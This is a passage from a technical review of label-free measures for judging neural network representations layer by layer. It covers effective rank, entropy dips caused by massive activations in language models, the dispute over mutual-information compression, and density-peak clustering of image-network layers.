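Two studies can therefore both report an "effective rank" for the same layer and differ by almost a factor of two. Higher orders and squaring both give more weight to the largest direction, so agreement between these scores only weakly confirms a finding. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that linear deficiencies in the representations account for most failures of self-supervised models to generalise, which is consistent with using effective rank to detect bad training.

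### RankMe's original experiments

In 2023, Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five self-supervised methods, using 11 image collections. Every model had a ResNet-50 as its main network. These methods add a small network, called a projector, after the main network during training and discard it afterwards. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the projector's output for 25,600 ImageNet images and compared it with the accuracy of probes on the main network's output.

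Within each method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. Rank on ImageNet was also almost proportional to rank on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99. Models whose training settings were chosen with RankMe were on average less than half a percentage point worse on ImageNet than models chosen with ImageNet labels. α-ReQ was less dependable. The learning rate it chose for VICReg gave 36.2% accuracy in probes on the projector's output, while RankMe's choice gave 59.7%, the best available.

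Garrido and colleagues call high rank "only a necessary condition" for good performance. On photographs of car models, the VICReg run with the highest rank was not the most accurate. They also advise against using RankMe to compare different training methods. All their comparisons, like those behind IdEst, were between networks and not between the layers of one network.

### High rank without more content

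Random noise can greatly raise effective rank. Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates and its content occupies ten directions with a singular value of 10 each, so RankMe is 10. If noise with a singular value of 1 is added along each of the other 990 directions, RankMe rises to about 880, even though the noise in any one direction has only a hundredth of the variance of a content direction. NE-Sum, which gives small directions less weight, rises from 10 to about 20. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that effective rank reliably detects collapse but is a poor measure of quality, because it counts directions that don't help to tell categories apart.

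Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that even a network with random weights can have a high effective rank. They also note that a linear transformation can give the cloud of activations almost any set of eigenvalues. If the transformation is reversible, an unrestricted linear probe can undo it and still read the same distinctions, whether the effective rank is close to 1 or to the maximum. The transformation does change how large the probe's weights have to be, which can matter when training data are scarce.

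LiDAR, an alternative to RankMe, treats each image as its own category and the altered copies of that image as its members. It scales down the directions in which copies of the same image differ, then computes an effective rank for the differences between images. It therefore depends on a human choice of alterations, as contrastive learning does. In a test on I-JEPA, the run with the highest RankMe had an accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 67.9% for the run with the highest LiDAR score and 70.6% for the best run. The rank of I-JEPA's representations also rose early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

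*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested small networks on simulated images whose content was known. The simulator drew each image from three numbers, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. The networks learned to give similar representations to two grainy renderings of the same three numbers. At each stage of training, Kakati measured how well linear readouts could recover the numbers from new images. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak.

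RankMe rose in all 13 declining runs when Kakati compared the network before the drop with the network at the end of training. Part of the rise came from a change in the average representation, which RankMe does not subtract, but the score still rose in 11 of the 13 runs after he subtracted it. In every run, choosing the version of the network with the highest RankMe would have meant choosing one from during or after the decline. Of the eleven scores he tracked, only α-ReQ consistently rated the declining runs as worse.

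One combination of the three numbers could no longer be read from the networks, though other combinations still could. Effective rank cannot detect this kind of change, in which one meaningful direction fades while several others grow. A rising rank therefore does not guarantee that a network has kept what it learned. It is unclear how common the problem is, because the experiment used a single simulator and small networks, and a network trained to fill in hidden parts of the same images showed no decline.

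### Width and the range of the fit

RankMe and NE-Sum can't exceed a layer's width (its number of coordinates), and they tend to grow with it. Arputharaj and colleagues computed both scores for artificial eigenvalues that followed exact power laws, with widths from 100 to 5,000. The scores increased with width even when the power law stayed the same. Dividing by the width, as Tsitsulin and colleagues had proposed for RankMe, corrected this when the eigenvalues were nearly equal, but when the eigenvalues fell off steadily, the divided scores decreased as width increased.

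*Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) instead divides the logarithm of the effective rank by the logarithm of its maximum, which is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of coordinates. The two corrections can give different results when layers differ in width. If inputs outnumber coordinates, an effective rank of 100 in a layer of width 1,000 and one of 400 in a layer of width 4,000 are both 10% of the width, but they score 0.67 and 0.72 on the logarithmic scale. This matters less in most transformers, where all the layers have the same width, than in a network like ResNet152, where the width changes with depth.

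α-ReQ has a different weakness. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/*i* up to the hundredth and as 1/*i*³ after that, a line fitted to the first hundred gives α = 1, the ideal value, and a line fitted to the rest gives α = 3. Arputharaj and colleagues found that many real image models have nearly flat eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop, which no single power law describes well. They fitted the line from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the width for every model. This makes the comparison consistent, but the choice of range is still arbitrary.

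### Entropy across the layers of language models

*Layer by Layer*, which found that intermediate layers usually do best on text tasks, also proposed an explanation based on matrix-based entropy. In its usual form, this is the Shannon entropy of the shares of the squared singular values. (The paper gives effective rank as a lower bound on the exponential of this entropy. With RankMe's unsquared values, the inequality runs the other way, as the table above shows with 1.99 and 1.11.)

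The score's meaning depends on what each row of the table represents. For dataset entropy, each row is the average of one text's token vectors, so the score describes how the texts are spread out. For prompt entropy, each row is one token of a single text. Low prompt entropy means that the tokens within a text vary mostly along a few directions, but different texts may still be easy to tell apart.

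In Pythia, a family of language models that process text from left to right, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. The dip is deeper in larger models and deepens during training. It is much shallower in BERT, which processes text in both directions. AIM, an image model that predicts patches in sequence, also has a dip, and its middle layers are its most accurate. *Layer by Layer* interprets the dip as an information bottleneck, in which the network discards detail and keeps what matters. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had interpreted Llama 3 similarly. In that model, lower entropy in the intermediate layers was associated with better performance on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.43).

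This reverses the argument for RankMe, because low entropy is now the good sign. Other researchers still prefer high entropy in language models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses high matrix entropy to select informative layers that help speed up text generation. In one Llama model, however, entropy was high at the first layer, so the method also requires the chosen layer to come after the middle. Without a rule like this, the score could favour a layer that has barely begun to process the text.

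### Massive activations

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a much simpler cause for the dip. In the middle layers of many language models, the vector of the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, becomes a thousand or more times longer than the others. The few enormous values responsible are called massive activations. They force the entropy down, as a short argument shows:

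1. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The squared singular values add up to *M* + *R*.
2. The largest squared singular value is the greatest sum of squared coordinates that the tokens have along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token alone contributes *M*.
3. The largest share is therefore at least *M* / (*M* + *R*).

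If the first of a text's 100 token vectors is 1,000 times longer than each of the others, the largest squared singular value makes up at least 0.9999 of the total. The exponential of the entropy is then at most about 1.0015, however the other 99 vectors are arranged. Without the long vector, it could be as high as 99.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this in six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. This length jumped at the same layer in a given model whatever the text, such as layer 5 in one Pythia model. To test the cause, they blocked the part of Llama 3's first layer that produces the long vector. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits in the later layers instead of falling to 0.02. In models where massive activations build up in several stages,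 they had to block every stage to prevent the drop in entropy.

This badly weakens the dip as evidence of abstraction. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token's vector can't depend on anything that follows. If every text begins with the same marker, that vector is identical for every text and contains no information about any of them, yet it largely determines the score. Prompt entropy still depends somewhat on content. *Layer by Layer* found that repeated tokens lowered it in the middle layers and that random tokens raised it, mostly in the early layers. But to learn how a layer arranges the words of a text, researchers should leave out the first token when computing the entropy.

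Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still partly accept the link with abstraction. They confirmed that tasks such as text classification and retrieval work best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is low, and they suggest that the model compresses information through massive activations. This overlap in depth can't show that the compression causes the good performance. Testing that would require removing the massive activations and checking whether the middle layers lose their advantage.

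*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found massive activations and a fall in effective rank at layer 11 of a DNA sequence model. It recommends using layer 10, just before the compression, to predict antibiotic resistance. This suggests that low entropy can be a poor guide to the best layer, since a researcher relying on it here would have chosen layer 11.

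Massive activations can also distort the point cloud of whole texts, depending on the pooling rule. Last-token pooling leaves out the first token of any text longer than one token. Mean pooling adds the first token's vector, divided by the number of tokens, to every text's representation, so short texts lie farther out along that vector than long ones. The direction of greatest variance in the cloud may then mostly reflect text length. Subtracting the average representation removes this effect only if all the texts have the same number of tokens.

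## Mutual information and the difficulty of estimating it

The Shannon entropy that RankMe computes from shares of variation originally measures uncertainty about an outcome, with the probabilities of the possible values in place of the shares. For a variable *X* that is equally likely to be any of four sentences, the entropy *H*(*X*) is log 4, which is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats with the natural logarithm. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

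*I*(*X*; *T*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*T*),

where *H*(*X*|*T*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains after someone has learned *T*. It is symmetric, it responds to any kind of dependence, however curved, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby and his colleagues expressed their preference for keeping only what is relevant as a formula. For an input *X* and a target *Y*, a good representation *T* minimises

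*I*(*X*; *T*) − β · *I*(*T*; *Y*),

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth relative to a bit about the input. Take the four English sentences about an ox, an elephant, a car and a motorcycle, with the topic (animals or vehicles) as the target. A layer that keeps all four apart has 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the topic. A layer that keeps only the topic has 1 bit about each. With β = 2 the scores are 0 and −1, so the second layer is better.

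The target half of this formula needs labels, here the topic of each sentence. Without them, a researcher can measure only the layer's information about the input, or the information shared by two views of the same content, such as the two halves of a photograph. Minimising the input half alone would be pointless because it would reward complete collapse.

### Why the input half is nearly empty

A deterministic network always gives the same input the same activations. If a layer also gives *N* equally likely inputs *N* different vectors, each vector identifies its input, so *I*(*X*; *T*) = log *N*. In the four-sentence example, *I*(*X*; *T*) is log 4 for both the meaning layer and the form layer. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite, because arbitrarily small differences in the activations can distinguish inputs.

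Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible rearrangement of the point cloud. It therefore can't depend on which inputs lie near each other, which is what a researcher looking for semantic structure wants to know.

The score could still vary between layers if some layers gave different inputs identical vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens to the last token's vector in a standard left-to-right language model. The paper also compares 100,000 prompts pair by pair in several models and finds no identical vectors at any layer. For that sample, the information about the input is therefore ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, at every layer. However, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors in one Llama model grew from 0.001 at the first layer to 0.620 at the last.

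Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the text with an algorithm that takes the vectors of all the tokens at one layer and tries candidate tokens from left to right. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Because the vectors already determine the text, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of computing it efficiently.

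To get a finite score that varies, researchers add noise or divide the range of each activation into bins. With binning, the score depends heavily on the bin width. Suppose a layer places four sentences at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11.5. With bins of width 1, each sentence falls into its own bin and the score is 2 bits. With bins of width 5, the sentences fall into two pairs and the score is 1 bit. With a single bin of width 20, the score is zero.

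### The dispute over compression

This dependence on bins was central to a dispute about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two categories. The hidden neurons used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and the researchers divided this range into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the labels in the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over a much longer second phase.

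Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the labels.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky, 2018) reproduced the compression with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, the measured information about the input only rose.

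A model with a single hidden neuron shows why tanh and ReLU differ. As the neuron's weight grows, tanh pushes almost all its outputs towards −1 or 1. Nearly every output then falls in one of the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues also found that networks could compress without the randomness in training that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as the cause, and that some networks generalised well without compressing. Perhaps the most serious problem for comparing layers is that they described a family of linear networks that all compute the same outputs from the same inputs but differ in measured information.

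According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Tishby's side replied that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". But a better estimator could not have settled the dispute, because the true mutual information in these networks is constant or infinite. The abstract of a later version of the critique makes this point, attributing the original claims to "assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information".

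Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the noise part of the network by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron. This makes the mutual information finite and well defined. A network trained to recognize handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors with or without the noise.

In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input did fall during training, when inputs of the same category moved so close together that the noise made them indistinguishable. At a given noise level, the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned score in the original, noiseless networks had followed the same grouping. With very narrow bins, that score stayed near ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats.

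They also corrected one claim by Saxe and colleagues, finding that networks without tanh can compress too if their representations form groups. But they found no evidence that compression makes a network generalise. When they constrained the weights so that tight groups could not form, compression disappeared and accuracy on new patterns was 98%, compared with 97% before.

*Information Bottleneck* avoided having to choose bins by studying quantized networks, which round their own activations to a fixed set of values. The mutual information in such a network is finite and can be computed exactly. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), this study found consistent compression only in the output layer.

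Binned information about the input therefore measures clustering, and its result depends on the bin width. It also stops working in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in their digit network, but a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of bins. Almost every one of 10,000 images got its own combination, so the score stayed close to ln 10,000 in all layers throughout training.

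### How much a sample can establish

Adding noise makes mutual information finite, but it can still be very hard to estimate. For one small network, Goldfeld and colleagues could guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats only with four billion samples. They used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator of a certain kind. Suppose a method takes *N* samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, with a probability of at least 96%, the bound it returns is no higher than

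2 ln *N* + 5 nats.

For a million samples, this is about 33 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take at least 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If *N* draws from a variable contain no repeats, we can't tell whether the variable has a few times *N*² equally likely values or vastly more. A method that has to be right in both cases can't certify much more than the entropy of the smaller set, which is a little over ln *N*² = 2 ln *N*. The same limit applies to mutual information because it can't exceed entropy, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on entropy.

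An estimator can overcome the limit by assuming something about the distribution. Lynn (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, handles recordings of 100 to 10,000 biological neurons by assuming that, for a given stimulus, the neurons respond independently of each other. This assumption helps little with a deterministic network, whose response to a given input doesn't vary.

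Another approach is to learn the estimator itself. *MIST* (2025) trains a neural network on a large collection of artificial distributions with known mutual information, and the network outputs an estimate and its uncertainty. The estimates are presumably less reliable for hidden representations that differ more from the artificial distributions.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of estimators on artificial data and on images paired so that the true mutual information was known. One family uses nearest neighbours, another trains a classifier to tell real pairs from random ones, and the third trains a generative model. Each did better than the others in some settings, so a study that ranks layers by mutual information should check whether a second estimator gives the same order.

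### Information between two views

The mutual information between two views of the same content is usually finite even without added noise, because neither view fully determines the other. But it is just as insensitive to rearrangement. In the four-sentence example, a sentence's English position identifies the sentence and therefore its Italian position. This is true even in the form layer, where the car and the motorcycle swap places between the languages, so the mutual information is 2 bits in both layers.

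Coarse bins show the difference between the two layers. If positions below 5 count as low and the rest as high, the English bin in the meaning layer always matches the Italian one, so the score is 1 bit. In the form layer, each of the four combinations of low and high occurs once, so the English bin does not help predict the Italian one and the score is zero.

Contrastive learning often uses a lower bound on this kind of information called InfoNCE. A scoring function *f*, known as the critic, rates how well each of *K* first views matches each of *K* second views. The bound is the average over *i* of

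log [*e*^*f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / ((1/*K*) Σⱼ *e*^*f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ))].

The contrastive estimate of mutual information is high when true pairs of views get much higher ratings than mismatched ones, but it can never exceed log *K*, where *K* is the number of pairs in a batch. With batches of 128 pairs, the maximum is 4.85 nats, however much information the views share.

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether mutual information explains why this training works. They trained networks to maximise bounds on the mutual information between the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier given the raw pixels of the top half was about 85% accurate.

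They first used networks that are invertible by design, so the true mutual information could not change. Accuracy still rose during training. They also trained the same kind of network so that a linear classifier did worse on its output than on raw pixels, again with no change in the mutual information.

In a second experiment, a more flexible critic gave a tighter bound, as theory predicts, but the resulting representations were barely better than pixels. A simple critic gave a looser bound and clearly higher accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the training works mainly because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. This would explain why the simple critic did better, since it can detect matches only if the network's representations make them easy to distinguish.

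Another drawback of mutual information for comparing representations is that it is the same in both directions. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* uses information imbalance partly for this reason.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of mutual information to count only what a reader with limited computational ability can extract. Their example is an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, even though someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

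The researcher first chooses a set *V* of allowed prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Let *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average value of −log *p* that any rule in *V* can achieve, where *p* is the probability that the rule gives to the correct value of *Y* after seeing *X*. Let *H*_V(*Y*) be the lowest value achievable without seeing *X*. The usable information is

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*).

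If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the data can increase usable information. Decryption does this, and so can a hidden layer that makes categories easier to separate. If *Y* is a set of labels and *V* contains the linear classifiers, usable information is what a linear probe measures, expressed in bits. A label-free version replaces the labels with another view or another representation.

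For rules that predict *Y* by a linear function with errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to *R*², the share of the variance in *Y* that the best linear prediction explains. Ordinary mutual information is 2 bits in both the meaning layer and the form layer, but predicting a sentence's Italian position from its English one gives an *R*² of 1 in the meaning layer and 0.001 in the form layer.

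Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear rules with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of samples. The number of coordinates affects this error only by changing the norm of the vectors.

The result now depends on the choice of reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a recent application, describes the measure as "observer-relative". A linear reader detects only content that lies along straight directions, so it misses a category that forms a ring around another. A reader that could memorise the four sentence pairs would score the form layer as high as the meaning layer. The reader also has to be weaker than the network for the measure to rank layers, because a reader that can compute everything the network's later layers can could do the remaining processing itself, and no later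 layer could then score higher than an earlier one.

*FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to choosing between text models without labels. It measures how much one model's representation of a text reduces uncertainty about another model's representation of the same text. Its estimator is a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes exact probabilities by turning a complicated distribution into a simple one through invertible steps. The flow receives the first model's representation through only 64 numbers, so it is also a restricted reader. Each result is divided by the number of coordinates to be predicted, and a model's score is the median of its results over all the other models.

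Across 11 datasets and eight models, the scores had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with rankings from labelled tasks. An older version of the method, which describes the distributions as mixtures of bell curves, had a correlation of −0.12. Kuznetsov and colleagues also found non-linear measures useful for judging how well models align.

The ranking covers only eight models, and four of them are versions of the same language model, Mistral 7B, so a model could score well partly because it resembles the others. This problem would be worse when comparing layers. Neighbouring layers of one network should predict each other easily whether or not they encode meaning, so the result would depend heavily on which representations the researcher chose as targets.

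## Clusters and density peaks

The mutual information that Goldfeld and colleagues measured turned out to reflect how much a layer's points had clustered. A researcher can also look for these clusters directly. If a layer has formed concepts such as dog and ship, its point cloud should have dense regions, each containing inputs of one kind, with sparser regions between them. Finding the dense regions shows which inputs the layer groups together, and a person can then judge what the inputs in each group have in common.

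The most familiar clustering method, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns *k* groups from any data, including perfectly evenly spread points. In the example of the ox and the elephant, the four English sentences sit at 0, 1, 10 and 11.5. With *k* = 2, the best solution is the two obvious pairs. With *k* = 3, it separates 10 from 11.5, although they are almost as close together as 0 and 1. Density-peak clustering does not fix the number of groups in advance.

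### How the density-peak method works

The method treats the point cloud as a landscape in which height stands for density. Doimo applies it to a hidden layer as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension *d* of the cloud.
2. For each point *i*, measure the distance *r*ᵢ to its *k*-th nearest neighbour (usually *k* = 30) and compute the density ρᵢ = *k* / (*N* · ω_d · *r*ᵢ^*d*). Here *N* is the number of points and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions.
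3. Mark a point as a candidate peak if it is denser than all its *k* nearest neighbours and is not itself among the *k* nearest neighbours of any denser point.
4. Assign every other point to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density. Following these links always leads uphill to a peak.
5. Where two peaks touch, find the densest point on the border, called the saddle. Merge the peaks if ln ρ_peak − ln ρ_saddle is smaller than 2*Z* · √(*e*²_peak + *e*²_saddle), where *e* = √((4*k* + 2) / (*k*(*k* − 1))) is the approximate statistical error of a log density. Repeat until every remaining peak passes.

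The last step removes bumps that could be accidents of sampling. The researcher chooses *Z*, which sets how strict the test is. With *k* = 30 and Doimo's value of 1.6, a peak survives only if it is at least 5.4 times as dense as the saddle. (An earlier paper by Doimo and others prints a slightly different formula, which gives a factor of 3.2.)

In high dimensions, small differences in distance are enough to pass this test. The difference in log density between a peak and a saddle is *d* · ln(*r*_saddle / *r*_peak), so for *d* = 20, the distance to the thirtieth neighbour needs to be only 9% longer at the saddle than at the peak. If the estimate of *d* is a quarter too low, every difference in log density is a quarter too small, and real peaks may merge. When *d* is high, estimates of it tend to be too low, so the method is likely to miss some groups.

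### Comparing groups with labels

Doimo uses two scores to check the result against ImageNet's categories afterwards. Neighbourhood overlap is the average share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that have the same label as it. (Between two layers, it is the average share of neighbours that are the same in both.) In the four-sentence example with *k* = 1, the overlap with the topics is 1 in the meaning layer, where every sentence's nearest neighbour has the same topic, and 0 in the form layer, where none does.

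The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares the groups as wholes. For every pair of points, the clusters and the labels agree if both put the two points together or both keep them apart. Let *A* be the number of pairs on which they agree, *P* the number of all pairs, and *E* the number of agreements expected from random groups of the same sizes. Then

ARI = (*A* − *E*) / (*P* − *E*).

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groups. The four sentences make six pairs. In the meaning layer, clusters and topics agree on all six pairs, so the ARI is 1. In the form layer, they agree on only two, fewer than the 3.33 expected by chance, so the ARI is −0.5.

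### The peaks of ResNet152

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, tracked the density peaks formed by 90,000 ImageNet photographs through the layers of ResNet152. In the raw pixels, two large peaks roughly separate light images from dark ones. By layer 34, this division is gone and only one peak remains. Near its centre are a few very plain images, such as dots or blobs on a uniform background. One of them is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 other images.

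Two large peaks appear again at layer 97, but now one contains mostly animals and the other mostly objects. At layer 142 they still hold 97% of the images, and the ARI with the division into animals and objects reaches 0.22. The two peaks break up within about ten more layers. At layer 145, some kinds of spider, insect, dog and four-wheeled vehicle have separate peaks. At layer 148, some peaks contain a single category, such as piggy banks, while others still combine several kinds of bird or ship. Over this stretch, the overlap with the 300 categories rises from 0.10 to 0.72.

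Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, the sudden formation of crystals in a liquid. In the middle of the network, it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's neighbours, but just after layer 142, a single layer replaces almost that many. The change was much smoother when they trained the same kind of network on handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The suddenness may therefore depend on ImageNet's many categories.

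The peaks at the output also form a hierarchy. The researchers joined them step by step, starting with the pairs that had the highest saddles between them, and got a family tree that separates mammals from other animals. Dogs, reptiles, birds and insects form their own branches, and similar breeds of dog are next to each other. The researchers used labels only to name the leaves. The result is impressive because ResNet152's training labels are 1,000 categories with nothing to indicate that two of them are both breeds of dog. The network must have picked up these relations from the photographs.

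Doimo trained a ResNet152 for 90 passes through the data, and its final ARI with the 300 categories was 0.45. The ARI was 0.55 for a publicly available version of the network, with a slightly different density estimate. During Doimo's training run, the ARI grew steadily to the end, while neighbourhood overlap grew mostly in the first 13 passes, so similar images became neighbours well before gaps opened between the groups.

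The density peaks showed where the broad division between animals and objects is clearest and where finer groups replace it. Doimo's linear probe for the same division couldn't show either, because it reached its best accuracy around layer 124 and stayed there until the output. A probe learns its boundary from labels, so it can separate categories even in a cloud of uniform density.

### More gradual change in the Vision Transformer

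In the Vision Transformer, which has 24 blocks, several peaks appear soon after the intrinsic dimension reaches its maximum. At block 7, one group of 7,000 images is 80% animals and another of 11,000 is 90% animals, but another 40,000 images are still in one mixed peak. Between blocks 13 and 18, about 16% of the images lie in more than 150 small groups that consist almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects. Neighbourhood overlap also rises more gradually than in ResNet152 and reaches 0.75 at the output.

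The Vision Transformer classifies more accurately than the public ResNet152, but both have a final ARI of about 0.55. The Vision Transformer's output has about 605 peaks for 300 categories. Many of these peaks are fairly pure, with a single category making up 86% to 88% of their images on average, but the ARI also falls when one category is spread over several peaks. A layer that separated spaniels photographed indoors from those photographed outdoors would therefore have a lower ARI, even if a person considered the distinction meaningful.

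### Image GPT and missing clusters

Image GPT, which was trained without labels, is the main evidence that a layer can encode meaning without having clusters. Its ARI with the 300 categories is essentially zero at every layer. Yet near layer 20, where its intrinsic dimension dips, on average 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours share its category, compared with about 0.3% for random neighbours. AlexNet, an older network trained on the labels, reaches only 37% at its output.

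Image GPT does have coarser groups. Most of its clusters of 100 to 3,000 images are at least 95% animals or at least 95% objects. For the 300 categories, however, similar images are close together but have no sparse region around them, so there is no border for the method to find. Someone who chose layers by the number or sharpness of their peaks could easily have overlooked this layer. The absence of clusters is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks semantic structure, particularly in a network not trained to separate categories.

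### Cluster Learnability and CLID

In *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used clustering to compare networks with a score called Cluster Learnability. A researcher runs k-means on the representations of *N* images, with about √*N* clusters, and treats the cluster numbers as labels. A simple classifier then predicts the cluster of each held-out image from the cluster of its nearest neighbour among the remaining images. The score is the share of correct predictions.

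A representation could form learnable clusters and still leave out many of the differences between images. Lu and colleagues therefore add intrinsic dimension as a measure of how much variety the representation can express. They rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the networks being compared and call the sum CLID.

CLID needs no true labels. The "labels" in its definition are cluster numbers that k-means computes from the representations. Lu and colleagues use ImageNet's categories only to check the score and to compute W-CLID, a variant that does need labels because it weights the score's two parts by fitting them to known accuracies.

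Across 28 self-supervised networks, the linear correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.74 for Cluster Learnability, 0.12 for intrinsic dimension and 0.92 for their sum, CLID. It was 0.13 for estimated mutual information between images and representations. The accuracy was that of a nearest-neighbour classifier with true labels. Cluster Learnability uses the same kind of classifier, which may have raised its correlation.

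Because of the rescaling, a network's CLID score depends on which other networks are in the comparison. It also depends on *k*, since every prediction is correct with one cluster and almost none is with one cluster per image. Lu and colleagues report an outlier, DeepCluster, which beat SimCLRv2 on both parts of the score but was less accurate. DeepCluster trains a network to predict its own k-means clusters, which may have raised its CLID score without a matching gain in accuracy.

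CLID also treats high intrinsic dimension as good, whereas Mordacq and colleagues treat it as bad. Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 vision models and mostly found lower dimension in the more accurate ones. In Lu and colleagues' data, dimension was nearly useless on its own and helped only in combination with learnability, so their results are no reason to prefer the layer with the highest dimension.

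Cluster quality scores can also fail when the clusters are good. Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024), in *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, trained small image networks with three self-supervised methods and ran k-means at regular intervals. With all three methods, the clusters matched the true categories better as probe accuracy rose. To test whether this improvement could be detected without labels, they ran k-means again with twice as many clusters and measured how well the two results matched. For SimCLR, this agreement correlated with probe accuracy at 0.71 to 0.76. For SimSiam, the correlation was zero on one image collection and −0.62 on the other. They also set *k* to the true number of categories, which nobody would know in a new field.

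### What the groups may follow instead

Even very clear groups can be unrelated to the content a researcher cares about. The two peaks in ResNet152's input, for example, reflect brightness. Density peaks and Cluster Learnability use only the positions of the points, so neither can distinguish the form layer of the four-sentence example from the meaning layer. A peak full of ship photographs might reflect the water in the background rather than the ships. To find out, a researcher would have to show the network ships on dry land.

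The language of a text can dominate in the same way. Suppose the meaning layer added 100 to the position of every Italian sentence. The English sentences would stay at 0, 1, 10 and 11.5, and the Italian ones would move to 100, 101, 110 and 111.5. K-means would then separate English from Italian if *k* were two, and would also separate animals from vehicles within each language if *k* were four. Both groupings exist in the data, so neither value of *k* is the correct one.

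The clusters also depend on how distance is measured. If one coordinate encodes brightness and another the difference between animals and objects, multiplying the brightness coordinate by a large number makes the method group inputs by brightness. Unlike a linear probe, a clustering method can't undo this scaling. Some researchers use the angle between vectors instead of the straight-line distance, which removes differences in length but can't correct the scaling of a single coordinate.

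Density peaks also depend on the scale of the density estimate. With *k* fixed at 30, Doimo found four peaks in ResNet152's input. With a method that chooses *k* for each point, and usually chose a smaller one, he found 49, most containing just a few images. An untrained ResNet152 had 50 to 100 peaks at every layer he examined, so a large number of peaks does not show that a network has learned anything. In VGG19, another image classifier, a pooling layer moved the animal and object peaks closer together. The method merged the two peaks, and the ARI fell even though the groups' members had not mixed.

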